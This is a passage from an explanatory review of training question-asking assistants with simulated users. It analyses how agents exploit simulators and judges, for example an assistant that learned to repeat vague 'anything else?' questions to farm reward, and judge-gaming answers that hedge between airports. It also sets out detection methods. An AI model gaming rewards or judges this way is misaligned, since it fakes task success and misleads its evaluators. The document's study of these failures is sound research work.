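| Could you tell me more? | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Which airport do you want to leave from? | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Do you have a seat preference? | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −0.58 |

With the cooperative simulator, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The two content-free questions have an average advantage of +0.58 and the two specific ones −0.58, so training reinforces the content-free questions. With the strict simulator, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the same, but the specific questions average +0.58 and the content-free ones −0.58.

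With the cooperative simulator, the airport question does as well as the content-free ones, but specific questions do worse on average because some miss, as the one about seats does. A content-free question always succeeds because the simulator has the hidden intent in its prompt and picks something from it to reveal. The simulator therefore identifies what is missing, which the assistant was supposed to learn to do. If specific questions succeed with probability p, content-free ones get 1 − p more reward on average. This difference is largest early in training, when the assistant is still bad at choosing what to ask about.

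Dividing by the standard deviation also lets small quirks have large effects. Suppose the two vague questions and the airport question earn 1, and the seat question earns 0.98 instead of 0. The advantages are still +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. So if the rewards in the group are otherwise equal, a simulator that reveals slightly more in reply to vague questions can push the assistant towards them as hard as one that reveals much more.

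The assistant has to try a vague question before it can learn to rely on it. If it asks such a question in 1% of attempts, the question will appear at least once in 4% of groups of four attempts and in 28% of groups of 32, the size that M R and colleagues used. Its use can then spread quickly. DAPO, the variant of GRPO that Deng and colleagues used, limits how much one update can change the probability of a word, but allows larger rises than falls so that rare, successful wordings can become common. If each update raised the probability of a question by 25%, the question would go from 1% of attempts to 50% in about 18 updates. The same process helps the assistant adopt good questions, since the algorithm can distinguish them from vague ones only by their reward.

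### The assistant that kept asking for "additional information"

In preliminary runs, Deng and colleagues saw their assistant settle on vague questions. These runs used τ-Bench's standard prompt, which tells the simulated customer to reveal information gradually. The customer took generic questions, such as whether it had any more information to provide, as a cue to reveal the next part of its goal, so the assistant earned high information-gain rewards by asking them repeatedly.

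The instruction to reveal things gradually was probably meant to make the simulated customer realistic, but it may have made the exploit worse. When the simulator reveals its goal in parts, the model can earn another reward each time it repeats a vague question, which it couldn't do if the simulator stated the whole goal the first time.

Deng and colleagues kept their reward but replaced the simulator's prompt with a strict one. Under the new prompt, questions like "Anything else?" and "Can you tell me more?" should get the reply "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked." The simulator can also ask the assistant to be more specific. If the assistant writes placeholder text instead of a question, the simulator replies, "Who are you talking to?" That last rule suggests the small model had sometimes copied a template from its instructions.

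The strict prompt restricts how the simulator replies to vague questions but does not tell it to answer specific ones narrowly. An assistant could still learn which specific-sounding questions prompt the simulator to restate its goal, as the one about payment did in the sneaker example. The prompt also makes the simulator less forthcoming than some real people, who do mention a budget when an agent ends with "Anything else?" That question can therefore be worth asking after the specific ones, but an assistant that always gets "No, that's all" in training has no reason to ask it.

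After training with the strict simulator, the assistant asked an average of 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2 before training. Its questions improved the five agents' results by an average of 3.7 percentage points, or 3.4 when calculated from the figures Deng and colleagues give for each agent. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved most, from 33.3% to 39.7%. An untrained model with 8 billion parameters helped this agent almost as much (39.6%), but it asked 2.7 questions per task, compared with 0.7 for the trained model. For this agent, training therefore reduced the number of questions without increasing their total benefit.

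Deng and colleagues give no figures for the exploit itself, such as how often the first assistant asked vague questions or how many tasks it helped to complete. The drop from 4.2 questions to 1.3 shows that the final assistant wasn't stuck in a loop, but the 4.2 comes from the untrained model, not from the one that had learned the exploit.

The test was also unlikely to detect the exploit, because it used the standard cooperative simulator and no people. That simulator still responds to vague questions, so an assistant that relied on vague questions might have scored well. A better experiment would train one assistant with each prompt, then test both with each simulator and with human customers.

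The reward curve also can't show whether the assistant learned the vague-question exploit, because learning it would have raised the reward too. The average reward rose from near zero to about 0.15 by step 200 of the final training and kept rising, which Deng and colleagues take as evidence of a stable training signal.

One of their comparisons suggests how much such results may vary by chance. They trained another version whose reward was the log-probability of the true goal after the answer, without subtracting the log-probability before the question. All the questions in a group follow the same conversation, so the subtracted term is the same for each and cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean. By the published formulas, the two versions should have learned the same thing, but their average success rates were 12.8% and 17.8%. The versions may have scored the decision not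 to ask differently. If they didn't, the five-point difference is probably noise, and it is about twice the 2.4 points that the trained assistant gained over asking nothing.

### When one reply dominates

The vague-question exploit came from one habit of one prompted model. *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* (Yu, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general weakness called simulator collapse. Many language models are mode-collapsed, meaning they give their most typical response nearly every time. An assistant that trains with such a model specialises in handling that response, and what it learns works poorly with other simulators and with people.

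*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this sameness in part to the human ratings that developers use to tune chat models. Annotators tend to prefer text that sounds familiar, and the paper identifies this preference as a basic reason why tuned models keep returning to the same answers. Giving each simulated user a different persona may not fix the problem. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reviews research in which models kept using assistant-like language even with a persona in the prompt.

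For example, suppose 60% of travellers answer an open question with useful details, and 40% say "No, that's all." If tuning on ratings in effect raises the probability of each reply to the fifth power and rescales the results to add up to 1, the simulator will give details 88% of the time. The table adds invented success rates for two ways of questioning to show how this affects the choice between them.

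| Strategy | Success with users who give details | Success with users who say "No, that's all" | Average with the simulator (88:12) | Average with people (60:40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask an open question | 90% | 20% | 82% | 62% |
| Ask specific questions | 80% | 70% | 79% | 76% |

Training with this simulator favours the open question by three points, although that question does 14 points worse with people. The simulator's usual reply matches what most people say, but it gives the less common reply, "No, that's all", too rarely to affect the choice of strategy. The two strategies would score the same if the simulator gave that reply one time in six.

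Yu and colleagues give a formal account of the collapse. A simplified version of the reasoning, which is not their theorem, starts by splitting the reward that a strategy π earns in training into two parts:

J_sim(π) = J_people(π) + G(π)

Here J_people is the strategy's average reward with people, and G is the amount by which the simulator overstates it. Training rewards only the sum, so adding 0.1 to G raises the reward as much as adding 0.1 to J_people. In the table, G is 20 points for the open question and 3 points for the specific ones, and that difference determines which strategy gets the higher reward in training.

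The size of G depends on how far the simulator's replies differ in frequency from people's. For a single exchange with rewards between 0 and 1,

|G(π)| ≤ ½ Σ_o |P_sim(o) − P_people(o)|

where the sum runs over the possible replies o. In the example, the right-hand side is ½ × (0.28 + 0.28) = 0.28, so no strategy could look more than 28 points better with the simulator than it is with people. Bringing the frequencies closer together lowers this limit for every strategy at once, including exploits that nobody has thought of. A strict prompt, by contrast, blocks only the exploit that its designers have noticed. In a longer conversation, the differences at each turn can add up, so the limit is looser.

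### Drawing from a wider range of replies

Yu and colleagues test two remedies. The simpler one, verbalized sampling, leaves the simulator's training alone and changes how it produces a reply. As Zhang, Yu and colleagues define it, the prompt asks the model for several responses with the probability of each, instead of for one response. A program can then draw one of them at random according to those probabilities. Asked whether there is anything else, the simulated traveller might produce this list:

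- "No, that's all." (0.45)
- "I'd like to keep it under £150." (0.35)
- "Can I change the date later?" (0.20)

Asked directly for one reply, the same model might mention the price limit nearly every time.

The stated probabilities can be fairly accurate. When *Verbalized Sampling* compared ways of asking a model to name a US state, direct prompting kept producing a few answers, such as California and Texas. With the new prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. In simulated conversations about giving to charity, the method also brought the spread of donations much closer to that of human donors, and the simulated donors resisted and changed their minds more realistically.

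Clarifying questions need more care than donations, because the facts in the hidden intent should not vary between replies. If the intent specifies Manchester, a list of possible answers to "Which airport?" should not give Leeds a probability of 0.2. Replies should vary in how much the traveller volunteers, how he phrases it and whether he understands the question. Also, no collection of text shows how many travellers say "No, that's all", so the model's figure is a guess, though it need not be a very good one. In the example above, any figure over one in six would have made specific questions the better strategy.

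Designers can also make the simulator's replies more varied by raising its temperature, which makes it choose less likely words more often. *LOGIGEN* (2026) found that with a low simulator temperature, reward rose during training while success with a different simulator fell.

Harder replies don't help if they are equally hard for every question. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained tool-using agents with simulated users whose replies lost information on the way to the agent. The researchers used these weak users throughout training, mixed them with ordinary ones, or introduced them on a schedule. None of these approaches served weak users better than training with users whose replies arrived complete.

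The advantage formula suggests a reason. If half of all replies disappear at random, the average reward falls from 1 to 0.5 for a content-free question and from 0.5 to 0.25 for a specific one. The rewards are noisier, but their order stays the same. The strict simulator changes the order because it withholds information only when the question is vague.

### Training the simulators too

The other remedy, co-training, updates the simulators along with the assistant. Yu and colleagues do this with a population of simulators. A strategy that exploits one simulator's most common reply earns less reward if the others reply differently. Because the simulators are also learning, their replies can change before the assistant has fully learned a strategy that depends on them.

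They tested both remedies on three benchmarks: τ²-Bench, CooperBench (a test of cooperation), and Persuasion for Good (in which one party tries to persuade the other to donate to charity). Compared with training on a single simulator, verbalized sampling improved success with held-out simulators by up to 9%, and co-training by up to 14%. They report a similar gain in a study with people. Training on a single simulator also made the assistants' own behaviour less varied, which both remedies prevented.

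These are the largest gains, not the averages, and none of the benchmarks is mainly about clarifying questions. τ²-Bench comes closest, because its agents have to get details from customers. Persuasion probably gains more from variety than booking does, since people have many reasons for refusing to donate, while a question about the departure airport has one right answer. A population of simulators would help with vague questions only if some of the simulators refused to answer them, because ten prompted models that all volunteer details would reward "Anything else?" as reliably as one.

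Much therefore depends on what the simulators are rewarded for. *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (2022) trained a simulator and a dialogue system together and gave both a reward of 1 if the conversation achieved the user's goals and 0 otherwise. A simulated traveller does best under this reward by stating every hidden detail in his first message. *DIAL* (2025) warns that rewarding a simulator for task success makes it more compliant. Rewarding it for making the assistant fail would favour a traveller who never answers questions.

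Rewarding the simulator for conveying its goal has a similar problem. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* points out that a simulator with a fully detailed goal can easily exploit a reward for coverage by reciting the details. The researchers therefore gave the simulator a more abstract version of the goal and had the judge measure coverage against the detailed one.

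Training the simulator and the dialogue system together is also less stable, because the reward for an equally good question may fall when the simulator changes. Chi, Zhuang and colleagues, in *Offline-to-Online Co-Evolutional User Simulator and Dialogue System*, describe this instability as a known difficulty of joint training. They note that the usual response is to update the two models in turns, which can leave the dialogue system with a worse policy than it could have learned.

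### Exploitation, judges and ordinary error

A low success rate with people doesn't by itself show that the assistant exploited its simulator. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (2026) separates two aims that research papers often leave unstated. Some researchers want the best possible score in the simulator, as they might in a game, while others use the simulator as a stand-in for the setting where the system will be used. An assistant that gets every hidden detail by asking "Anything else?" achieves the first aim, but not the second if real travellers just answer "No" to that question.

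An example from robotics shows how exploitation differs from mere inaccuracy. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined simulators that had learned to predict a walking robot's movements from 10,000 recorded moments, none of which was a fall. The simulators were accurate on recordings they had not seen. But when researchers used them to train walking policies, the simulators predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes, while the same policies fell in all 80 episodes of a physics-based test. Training had led the policies to movements 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the original researchers' policy, and the simulators' errors on these movements favoured the policies by predicting that the robot would stay upright.

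An assistant's score can mislead in three ways, and they call for different repairs.

| Problem | What happens | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the answering simulator | The assistant learns questions that get more out of this simulator than out of other users | The gain shrinks when another simulator or a person answers and the judge stays the same |
| Exploiting the judge | The assistant learns to produce results that the judge overrates | The gain shrinks when another judge or a fixed rule scores the same conversations again |
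| Ordinary mismatch | The simulator differs from people, but the assistant has not learned to profit from the difference | The untrained assistant shows a similar gap, and training does not widen it in the assistant's favour |

Testing the untrained assistant is an important part of this comparison because testing only the trained one wouldn't show how much of the gap between simulator and people appeared during training. Suppose the untrained assistant succeeds in 40% of tasks with the simulator and 35% with people. If training raises those rates to 80% and 75%, the simulator is a little too easy, but the whole gain carries over to people. If training raises them to 80% and 45%, only 10 of the 40 points carry over, and exploitation becomes a likely explanation. The gap is then 35 points, 30 of which appeared during training.

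A gap can also widen without exploitation. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) studies how simulators fitted to conversations with some assistants can become unreliable with others. The same problem can arise during training because the assistant changes. To distinguish this from exploitation, researchers have to read the conversations and check whether the simulator's errors raise or lower the assistant's reward. For example, the reward rises if the simulator volunteers details whenever the trained assistant asks something vague, but falls if it occasionally answers "Leeds" instead of "Manchester".

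*From Self-Evolving Data to Verifiable-Reward RL for Interactive Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports that open-source models behaved unstably when they played customers in τ²-Bench tasks where the customer also has tools to operate. Faults like this add noise to training, as inconsistent answers do, but the assistant can exploit them only if some of its messages trigger them less often than others.

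An assistant can exploit a judge without involving the user. If the judge reads only the assistant's final message, the assistant might write that it has found a flight "from Manchester, or from Leeds if you prefer." A lenient judge could pass the check for Manchester even though the assistant never asked about the airport. Comparing the actual booking with the hidden intent would expose this without a new conversation. A simulator can also exploit a judge when the simulator is the model being trained. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* cites research in which training for a judge's approval led to reward hacking and made real people's replies less probable under the model.

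When one model both answers the assistant's questions and judges the result, researchers need to replace it in one role at a time. If they replace it in both and the score falls, they can't tell which role the assistant had exploited.

Examining the questions themselves can provide an earlier warning. When Kong and colleagues compared specific questions with vague openers, they also matched the two for length, in case the openers had a high information gain only because they drew long replies. Such a comparison requires defining what counts as a specific question for each task.

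*RAGEN-2* suggests a measure that doesn't need such definitions. It finds that training can turn the reasoning that language-model agents write before they act into boilerplate that no longer depends on the task. Entropy, the usual monitor, misses this because it measures only how much the reasoning varies for the same input. The researchers instead estimate mutual information, which is high when one can tell from the reasoning which input produced it. Mutual information correlated with final performance much more closely than entropy did.

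That work did not study questions, but its mutual information calculation also applies to them. Suppose an assistant has eight wordings of "Is there anything else?" and picks one at random for every request. Its questions have three bits of entropy for any single request, which looks healthy, but the mutual information between request and question is zero. Another assistant has eight specific questions, each the right one for an eighth of the requests, and always picks the right one. Its questions vary just as much overall, but the mutual information is three bits. A fall towards zero during training would be a reason to read the questions, but it would not prove exploitation, because an assistant whose users all leave out the same detail should ask them all the same question.

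## Training simulators on human conversations

Verbalized sampling and co-training make a prompted simulator's replies more varied, but the replies still come from a model tuned to be a helpful assistant. Researchers can instead train a model on messages that real users wrote. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM-8b, a simulator with 8 billion parameters, on the user messages in WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT logs that Huang also used.

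### From a chat log to a simulated user

The recipe has four steps.

1. The researchers removed near-duplicates from WildChat, which left 384,336 English conversations, and divided them so that no user appeared in both the training and the test data.
2. GPT-4o read each complete conversation and summarised what the user wanted, leaving out the details.
3. The researchers then "flipped" the conversation. Each user message became something to predict from the summary and everything written before it. After the assistant's last message, the correct prediction was a marker that ends the conversation.
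4. They trained Llama 3 on these examples, starting from the base version, which can continue text but has had no tuning as an assistant.

Suppose a log shows a user writing "flights to lisbon next wk?" The assistant asks for the departure airport, the user answers "manchester", the assistant lists flights, and the user leaves. The summary might be "The user wants to book a flight to Lisbon." The model learns from this log to write the first message, to answer "manchester" when asked, and to stop after the list.

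The level of detail in the summary is a compromise. Researchers need a summary to steer the simulator towards the task they want to study, but if it includes every detail, the simulator mostly copies them out. A vague summary is awkward for training an assistant to ask questions, though, because computing the reward requires a specific airport to check against. If the summary doesn't name one, the simulator has to make one up. Designers can add the airport to the summary, but the simulator is then given a kind of summary it wasn't trained on.

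### Why better assistants can make worse users

Naous and colleagues used perplexity to measure how well various models predicted what people wrote in PRISM, a separate collection of conversations. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the real messages. UserLM-8b scored 7.4. The chat version of Llama with 1 billion parameters scored 20.8, and the more capable version with 8 billion did worse, at 36.3.

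Fine-tuning did not fully undo this. When the researchers started from the chat versions, perplexity after training was 18.5 for the small model and 27.3 for the large one, compared with 10.3 and 7.4 when they started from the base versions. They suggest that tuning a model as an assistant, often on synthetic text, moves it away from the way users write.

Assistant tuning also affects how the simulator behaves. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, picked an answer in 61% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 20% and UserLM-8b in 6%. An assistant trained with GPT-4o as the user could therefore learn to ask for the answer instead of working it out. In another test, the assistant suggested a different topic. GPT-4o kept to its original request in 71% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 89%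 and UserLM-8b in 95%.

The results of Naous and colleagues do not fully support their conclusion that better assistants make worse simulators. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o-mini on three of their six measures, including the variety of its opening messages. In the Sim2Real study, stronger models within OpenAI's GPT series tended to be better simulators. The evidence that assistant tuning makes a model less like a user is more consistent than the evidence that greater capability does.

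UserLM-8b was also much better at recognising when the real user had stopped. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed endings and false ones, was 63.5 out of 100, compared with 1.4 for GPT-4o. A simulator that leaves would give an assistant some exposure to losing users, which patient simulators don't provide. But the logs don't record whether people left because they were satisfied or because they had given up, so departure alone is a poor basis for reward.

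### GPT-4o's lower score with UserLM

To see how the choice of simulator affects an assistant, the researchers had GPT-4o help simulated users with 65 tasks, either math word problems or short Python programs. Each simulator held ten conversations per task.

| | GPT-4o as the user | UserLM-8b as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's score | 74.6% | 57.4% |
| Task information the user revealed | 84.7% | 76.7% |
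| Required information repeated | 9.4% | 54.3% |
| Demands added | 1.1% | 43.8% |
| Range of conversation length | 4.0–5.4 turns | 2.1–6.7 turns |

The researchers attribute the fall to UserLM's more varied and realistic behaviour, but the simulator also left out more of the task and often changed it. About a fifth of the demands it added concerned names, such as what to call a function. An assistant that complied could fail an automatic test that calls the function by its original name. The lower score shows that UserLM is harder to work with, but because the experiment had no human users, it doesn't show that 57.4% is closer to what people would have achieved with the assistant.

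During training, asking a clarifying question is worthwhile when the simulated user has left out a detail it can supply. But if the simulated user answers wrongly or invents a demand that conflicts with the scoring, a good question can go unrewarded.

### MIMESIS: reasons and difficult behaviour

Meta's *MIMESIS* has two versions, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Its training starts much like UserLM's but on a larger scale, with 21.2 million examples from 62 collections of text, followed by two further stages.

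The first addresses a gap in chat logs, which record what people wrote but not why. It trains the simulator on ThoughtTrace, a set of 2,155 conversations in which users reported their reasons for each message and their reactions to the assistant's replies. The simulator learns to write a private thought and then a message, and the assistant sees only the message.

Without this stage, the model almost stopped reasoning. On one of the researchers' test tasks, the original 9-billion-parameter model wrote a median of 540 words before answering and scored 60.7. After training on messages alone and then reinforcement learning, it wrote one word and scored 36.0. With the reported thoughts included, it wrote 583 words and scored 63.0.

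The last stage is reinforcement learning on 24 tasks, one of which teaches 13 difficult behaviours. The researchers had GPT-5.6 search ThoughtTrace for uncooperative users and merge the 862 instances it found into these 13 types. In the most common type, with 285 instances, users judged an answer by a standard they had never stated. In another 94 instances, users added requirements after the assistant had made progress, and in 78 they declined a clarifying question or answered only part of it.

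The simulator practises these behaviours as a customer in support scenarios with fixed facts and policies. A judge model gives each conversation four scores, and the reward is

r = (2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5

where e measures whether the assigned behaviour appeared, p whether it came at a suitable moment, n how natural the conversation was and c whether it fitted the scenario. The reward is halved if the simulator announces the behaviour instead of showing it. Early in training the 9-billion-parameter version did this in 41% of conversations, with lines such as "as a frustrated customer, I will now...".

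Consistency with the scenario counts for only a tenth of the reward, so a simulated customer who showed the right behaviour convincingly but contradicted every fact could still receive 0.9. However, consistency hardly changed during training. A bigger problem may be that difficult behaviour is more frequent in the practice conversations than in real ones. Two thirds of the practice conversations called for one of the 13 types of difficult behaviour, while the 862 real instances came from at most 40% of the ThoughtTrace conversations.

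In one retail task, the customer wants to exchange a desk lamp but doesn't like sharing information. The human participant asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then gave them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave identifying details straight away. MIMESIS-4B came closest to the human, hesitating before it cooperated, but the larger MIMESIS-9B kept refusing and eventually asked for a transfer. With MIMESIS-9B as the simulated user, an assistant would have earned no reward for asking a necessary question that worked with the human participant.

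On average, though, MIMESIS-9B appears well matched to people on τ-Bench. Across levels of task difficulty, the agent's success rate differed from its rate with people by 6.9 percentage points, compared with 18.8 when GPT-5.5 played the customer. This comparison may be flawed, because the paper names GPT-5.5 as the agent but gives its success rate with people as 63.6%, which is exactly the Sim2Real figure for GPT-5.2. If the researchers reused those human conversations, the simulated customers dealt with a newer agent than the people did. In that case, other simulators would seem easier to deal with than people partly because the agent had improved, and MIMESIS-9B would be harder to deal with than people.

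### Assistants trained with MIMESIS

The researchers next froze the simulator and used it to train Qwen3-8B as an agent. They trained another copy in the same way with GPT-5.5 as the user. They trained the agents in five environments and tested them in eight, with nine user models that had not been used to train either agent. The agent trained with MIMESIS had the higher overall score with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1 for the other agent.

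The overall scores are not plain averages of the paper's environment scores, so the table shows four of the environments separately, with scores averaged over the nine user models. TravelGym is about finding out a traveller's preferences, and IntentionGym is about clarifying vague requests. The environments use different scales, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Environment | Untrained | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | MIMESIS plus coaching |
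|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelGym | 6.4 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| TauGym (customer service) | 2.4 | 14.1 | 15.6 | 14.3 |
| FunctionGym (hidden rules) | 1.0 | 6.3 | 20.5 | 17.0 |
| IntentionGym (not used in training) | 174.6 | 164.9 | 192.9 | 185.0 |

IntentionGym is the most relevant of these to clarifying questions, and its results most clearly favour a simulator trained on human conversations. Training with GPT-5.5 as the simulator made the agent worse at IntentionGym, while training with MIMESIS made it better. The MIMESIS-trained agent also did better than the GPT-5.5-trained one with every user model. In TravelGym, changing the simulator made almost no difference.

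The last column adds a method that uses the simulator's private thoughts. After each exchange, a coaching model reads the thought and the user's next message, then writes a short note on how the agent's reply could have been better. A copy of the agent sees this note and estimates how probable each word of the original reply is, and training gives more weight to the more probable words. The real agent never sees the notes. The method raised the overall average to 31.1 but, with all nine users, lowered the score on IntentionGym, which measures clarification.

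The training objective mattered about as much as the simulator. In the MIMESIS experiments, training with Kong and colleagues' information-gain method and the same simulator gave an average of 26.6, close to the result of ordinary training with GPT-5.5.

These scores have no error margins, and all nine users were language models. One of them, Osim-8B, was new to the agent but somewhat related to the simulator, because it comes from the project that supplied much of MIMESIS's training material. That connection can't explain the 4.3-point improvement with GPT-5.6, which is good evidence that the agent did not simply learn MIMESIS's habits. However, the test would not detect whether the agent had learned a habit common to all these models.

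### Poor resemblance on τ-Bench and better assistants

On τ-Bench, UserLM-8b resembled people less than GPT-4o-mini did, according to the Sim2Real study's index. But Suh and colleagues fine-tuned a simulator on human chat messages in a similar way, and an assistant trained with it was better than one trained with a role-playing model. These results don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different simulators, tasks and measures.

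| | UserLM-8b on τ-Bench | Suh and colleagues' simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The user's task | Follow detailed customer instructions | Get help with everyday chatbot requests |
| What the researchers measured | How closely the simulated customer's habits and the agent's results matched those with people | How well the trained assistant performed |

UserLM is poorly suited to τ-Bench. It learned from brief summaries, but τ-Bench gives it names, order numbers and conditions that it must track accurately. A simulator that mixes up its instructions will score poorly on τ-Bench even if it would write a convincing request to a chatbot.

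MIMESIS offers some support for this explanation. On a five-part version of the index, which omits the survey, it scored 73.9 without training on difficult behaviours and 80.2 with it, compared with 76.7 for GPT-5.5. The training on difficult behaviours used customer-support scenarios similar to τ-Bench's. Practice with such instructions may therefore be what UserLM lacked, and learning from human conversations need not prevent a good score.

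A simulator scores worse on the index if it is less polite or more verbose than people, but differences that affect every question equally cancel out in training. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical customer-service agents, one with UserLM and one with a role-playing model, and then test both with people.

### How mismatch builds up over a conversation

Even a simulator that is nearly right at each turn can mislead an assistant in a long conversation. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, extend to many turns the kind of limit described earlier for a single exchange. Let δ_i be the simulator's average error at turn i, found by adding up the differences between its probability and a person's for every possible reply. If a conversation has H turns and the reward at each turn lies between −R_max and R_max, then

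|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max Σ_i (H − i) δ_i, for i = 0 to H − 1

where J_real and J_sim are the assistant's average total rewards with people and with the simulator. An unrealistic reply at turn i changes the conversation that both sides see from then on. It can therefore distort the reward at that turn and at every later one, which is H − i turns in all.

Suppose the error is 0.05 at every turn and R_max is 1. The limit for four turns is 0.05 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 0.5, and for eight turns it is 1.8. The limit grows with the square of the number of turns.

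This quadratic growth comes from adding up rewards at every turn. Most systems in this field, including Wang and colleagues' system, reward the final result. By the same reasoning, only the difference between the finished conversations then matters, and the limit is R_max Σ_i δ_i. In the example, this limit is 0.2 for four turns and 0.4 for eight, so it grows in proportion to length. Both formulas are worst cases, since errors at different turns may cancel out or not affect the reward.

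The argument also applies to training on fixed records, where the mismatch arises because the assistant practises on conversations that another assistant conducted. If the assistant being trained makes a mistake at the first turn, it enters a kind of conversation it has never seen and has not learned to recover from.

To reduce both kinds of mismatch, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter simulator, which they call "aligned", then trained a 4-billion-parameter assistant in live conversations with it. They compared this method with other ways of training the same assistant. BLEU, in the last column, measures how much of the edited document's wording matches a reference version.

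| How the assistant trained | Maths: correct answers | Document editing: BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| On fixed conversation records | 85.0% | 33.8 |
| With a prompted simulator | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| With the fine-tuned simulator | 91.5% | 34.6 |

The two simulators gave similar results in maths, where the 2.2-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation for the prompted simulator (3.4). In document editing, training with the prompted simulator made the assistant worse. Wang and colleagues report that prompted simulators accept flawed work and reveal the correct answer too early, which an assistant can learn to exploit.

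The paper presents the method as training on real human conversations, but its appendix says the simulator learned from conversations in which Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, played the user. The same model played the user in the final tests and judged the maths answers. The experiment therefore shows that an assistant benefits from practising on an imitation of its test user. This supports the general idea that a mismatch between training and test users matters, but it provides no evidence about people.

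### What old conversations leave out

The people in human logs were also reacting to the assistants of the time, not to the one being trained. If those assistants usually guessed instead of asking, the logs contain few answers to clarifying questions, so a simulator trained on them has little basis for predicting how a user would respond to several good questions in a row. None of Naous and colleagues' six measures tests whether UserLM answers a sensible clarifying question as a person would.

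Labels can make this worse. To control what sort of user they get, researchers often label each recorded conversation (for example, "easily frustrated") and train the simulator to behave according to the label. *Controllable User Simulation* shows that this goes wrong when the label depends on how the conversation turned out. If a user was labeled "easily frustrated" because the original assistant was unhelpful, the simulator will act frustrated with a new assistant too, however helpful it is.

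In the paper's example, an agent recommends one of two items, and users buy the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half of the recorded conversations are labeled "successful purchase". A new agent that always recommends the better item should succeed 80% of the time. But if evaluators draw the labels at the old rate and the simulator acts them out, the new agent still appears to succeed only 50% of the time, so an assistant in training would get no extra reward for the improvement.

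Over many turns this becomes what the researchers call controllability collapse. Imagine correcting the simulated conversations by giving each a weight, equal to how probable the user's messages really are with the new assistant divided by how probable the simulator makes them. The weight for a whole conversation is the product of the weights at each turn. If the weights at every turn have a variance of at least η, the variance for T turns is at least

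(1 + η)^T − 1

With η = 0.1, that is 0.61 after five turns and 5.7 after twenty. A few conversations then dominate any corrected average, and the estimate becomes useless. More fluent text doesn't help, because the problem is what the label means. The estimate collapses only if the label depends on the assistant's behaviour at every turn, so a label fixed before the conversation, such as the user's age, doesn't cause this problem.

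UserLM's intents may have a mild form of this fault, since GPT-4o wrote them after reading the complete conversation. Suppose the traveller asked only for a flight, and he agreed when the original assistant suggested a hotel. The intent could then include both a flight and a hotel, and the simulator might ask for both at once. A new assistant would get no practice at finding out whether he wanted a hotel.

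*Controllable User Simulation* proposes three remedies. Designers can use only traits settled before the conversation began, have the simulator update a state such as mood from what has happened so far, or tell the simulator which assistant it is talking to. The third is awkward in reinforcement learning because the assistant changes with every update. The first two combine well for clarifying questions. For example, a simulated traveller could start with low patience, lose more after an irrelevant question and regain some after a useful one.

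### Learning from experts without a simulator

Learn-to-Ask, a method unrelated to the shopping study *Learning to Ask*, trains an assistant without simulated users. It uses recorded dialogues between experts and the people they were helping. The rest of each dialogue determines what the assistant should ask at a given point. For example, if a travel agent went on to ask about the airport and the price limit, a proposed question about the airport earns credit and one about seats does not. If the agent asked nothing more, the assistant should stop asking as well.

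Learn-to-Ask partly answers Li and colleagues' objection that a transcript contains answers only to the questions somebody asked. It doesn't need an answer to the assistant's own question, because it checks whether the question seeks information that the expert also sought. It also has no simulated user to volunteer details or to reward "Anything else?". But it judges questions by what the expert sought, so a useful question about flexible dates gets no reward if the travel agent never thought of it.

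The assistant also learns from conversations that the expert conducted, the mismatch that Wang and colleagues warn about. Their own results suggest that this mismatch can be the lesser problem. In document editing, the assistant trained on fixed records did much better than the one that practised with a prompted simulator and almost as well as the one that practised with the fine-tuned simulator.

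## Checks that need no human participants

Researchers can look for simulator exploitation before they recruit participants. They can change the simulated user, read the transcripts, replace the assistant's questions with empty ones, or have the simulator talk to a deliberately bad assistant. These checks need little more than computing time, but each can miss some exploitation.

### Held-out simulators during training

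To watch for exploitation during training, researchers save copies of the assistant (checkpoints) at intervals. They test each checkpoint on the same tasks, scored the same way, with both the training simulator and a held-out simulator that runs on a different model. If the assistant is getting better at its job, both scores should rise. If only the score with the held-out simulator falls, the assistant is learning something that works only with the training simulator.

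*LOGIGEN* shows this happening. The researchers trained Qwen-32B twice as a customer-service agent, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated customer. The simulator's temperature was 0.1 in one run, which made its replies highly predictable, and 1.0 in the other. They tested both agents on τ²-Bench, once with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer and once with GPT-4.1, which was not used in training.

| | Trained at temperature 0.1 | Trained at temperature 1.0 |
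|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | Rises faster and higher | Stays lower |
| Test with DeepSeek-V3.2 | High and stable | Stable |
| Test with GPT-4.1 | Rises, then falls | Stable or improving, and eventually the better of the two |

The results diverged most clearly in retail tasks. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, the low-temperature agent's score peaked around steps 600 to 700 and then dropped sharply. Neither the training reward nor the test with DeepSeek-V3.2 showed this drop.

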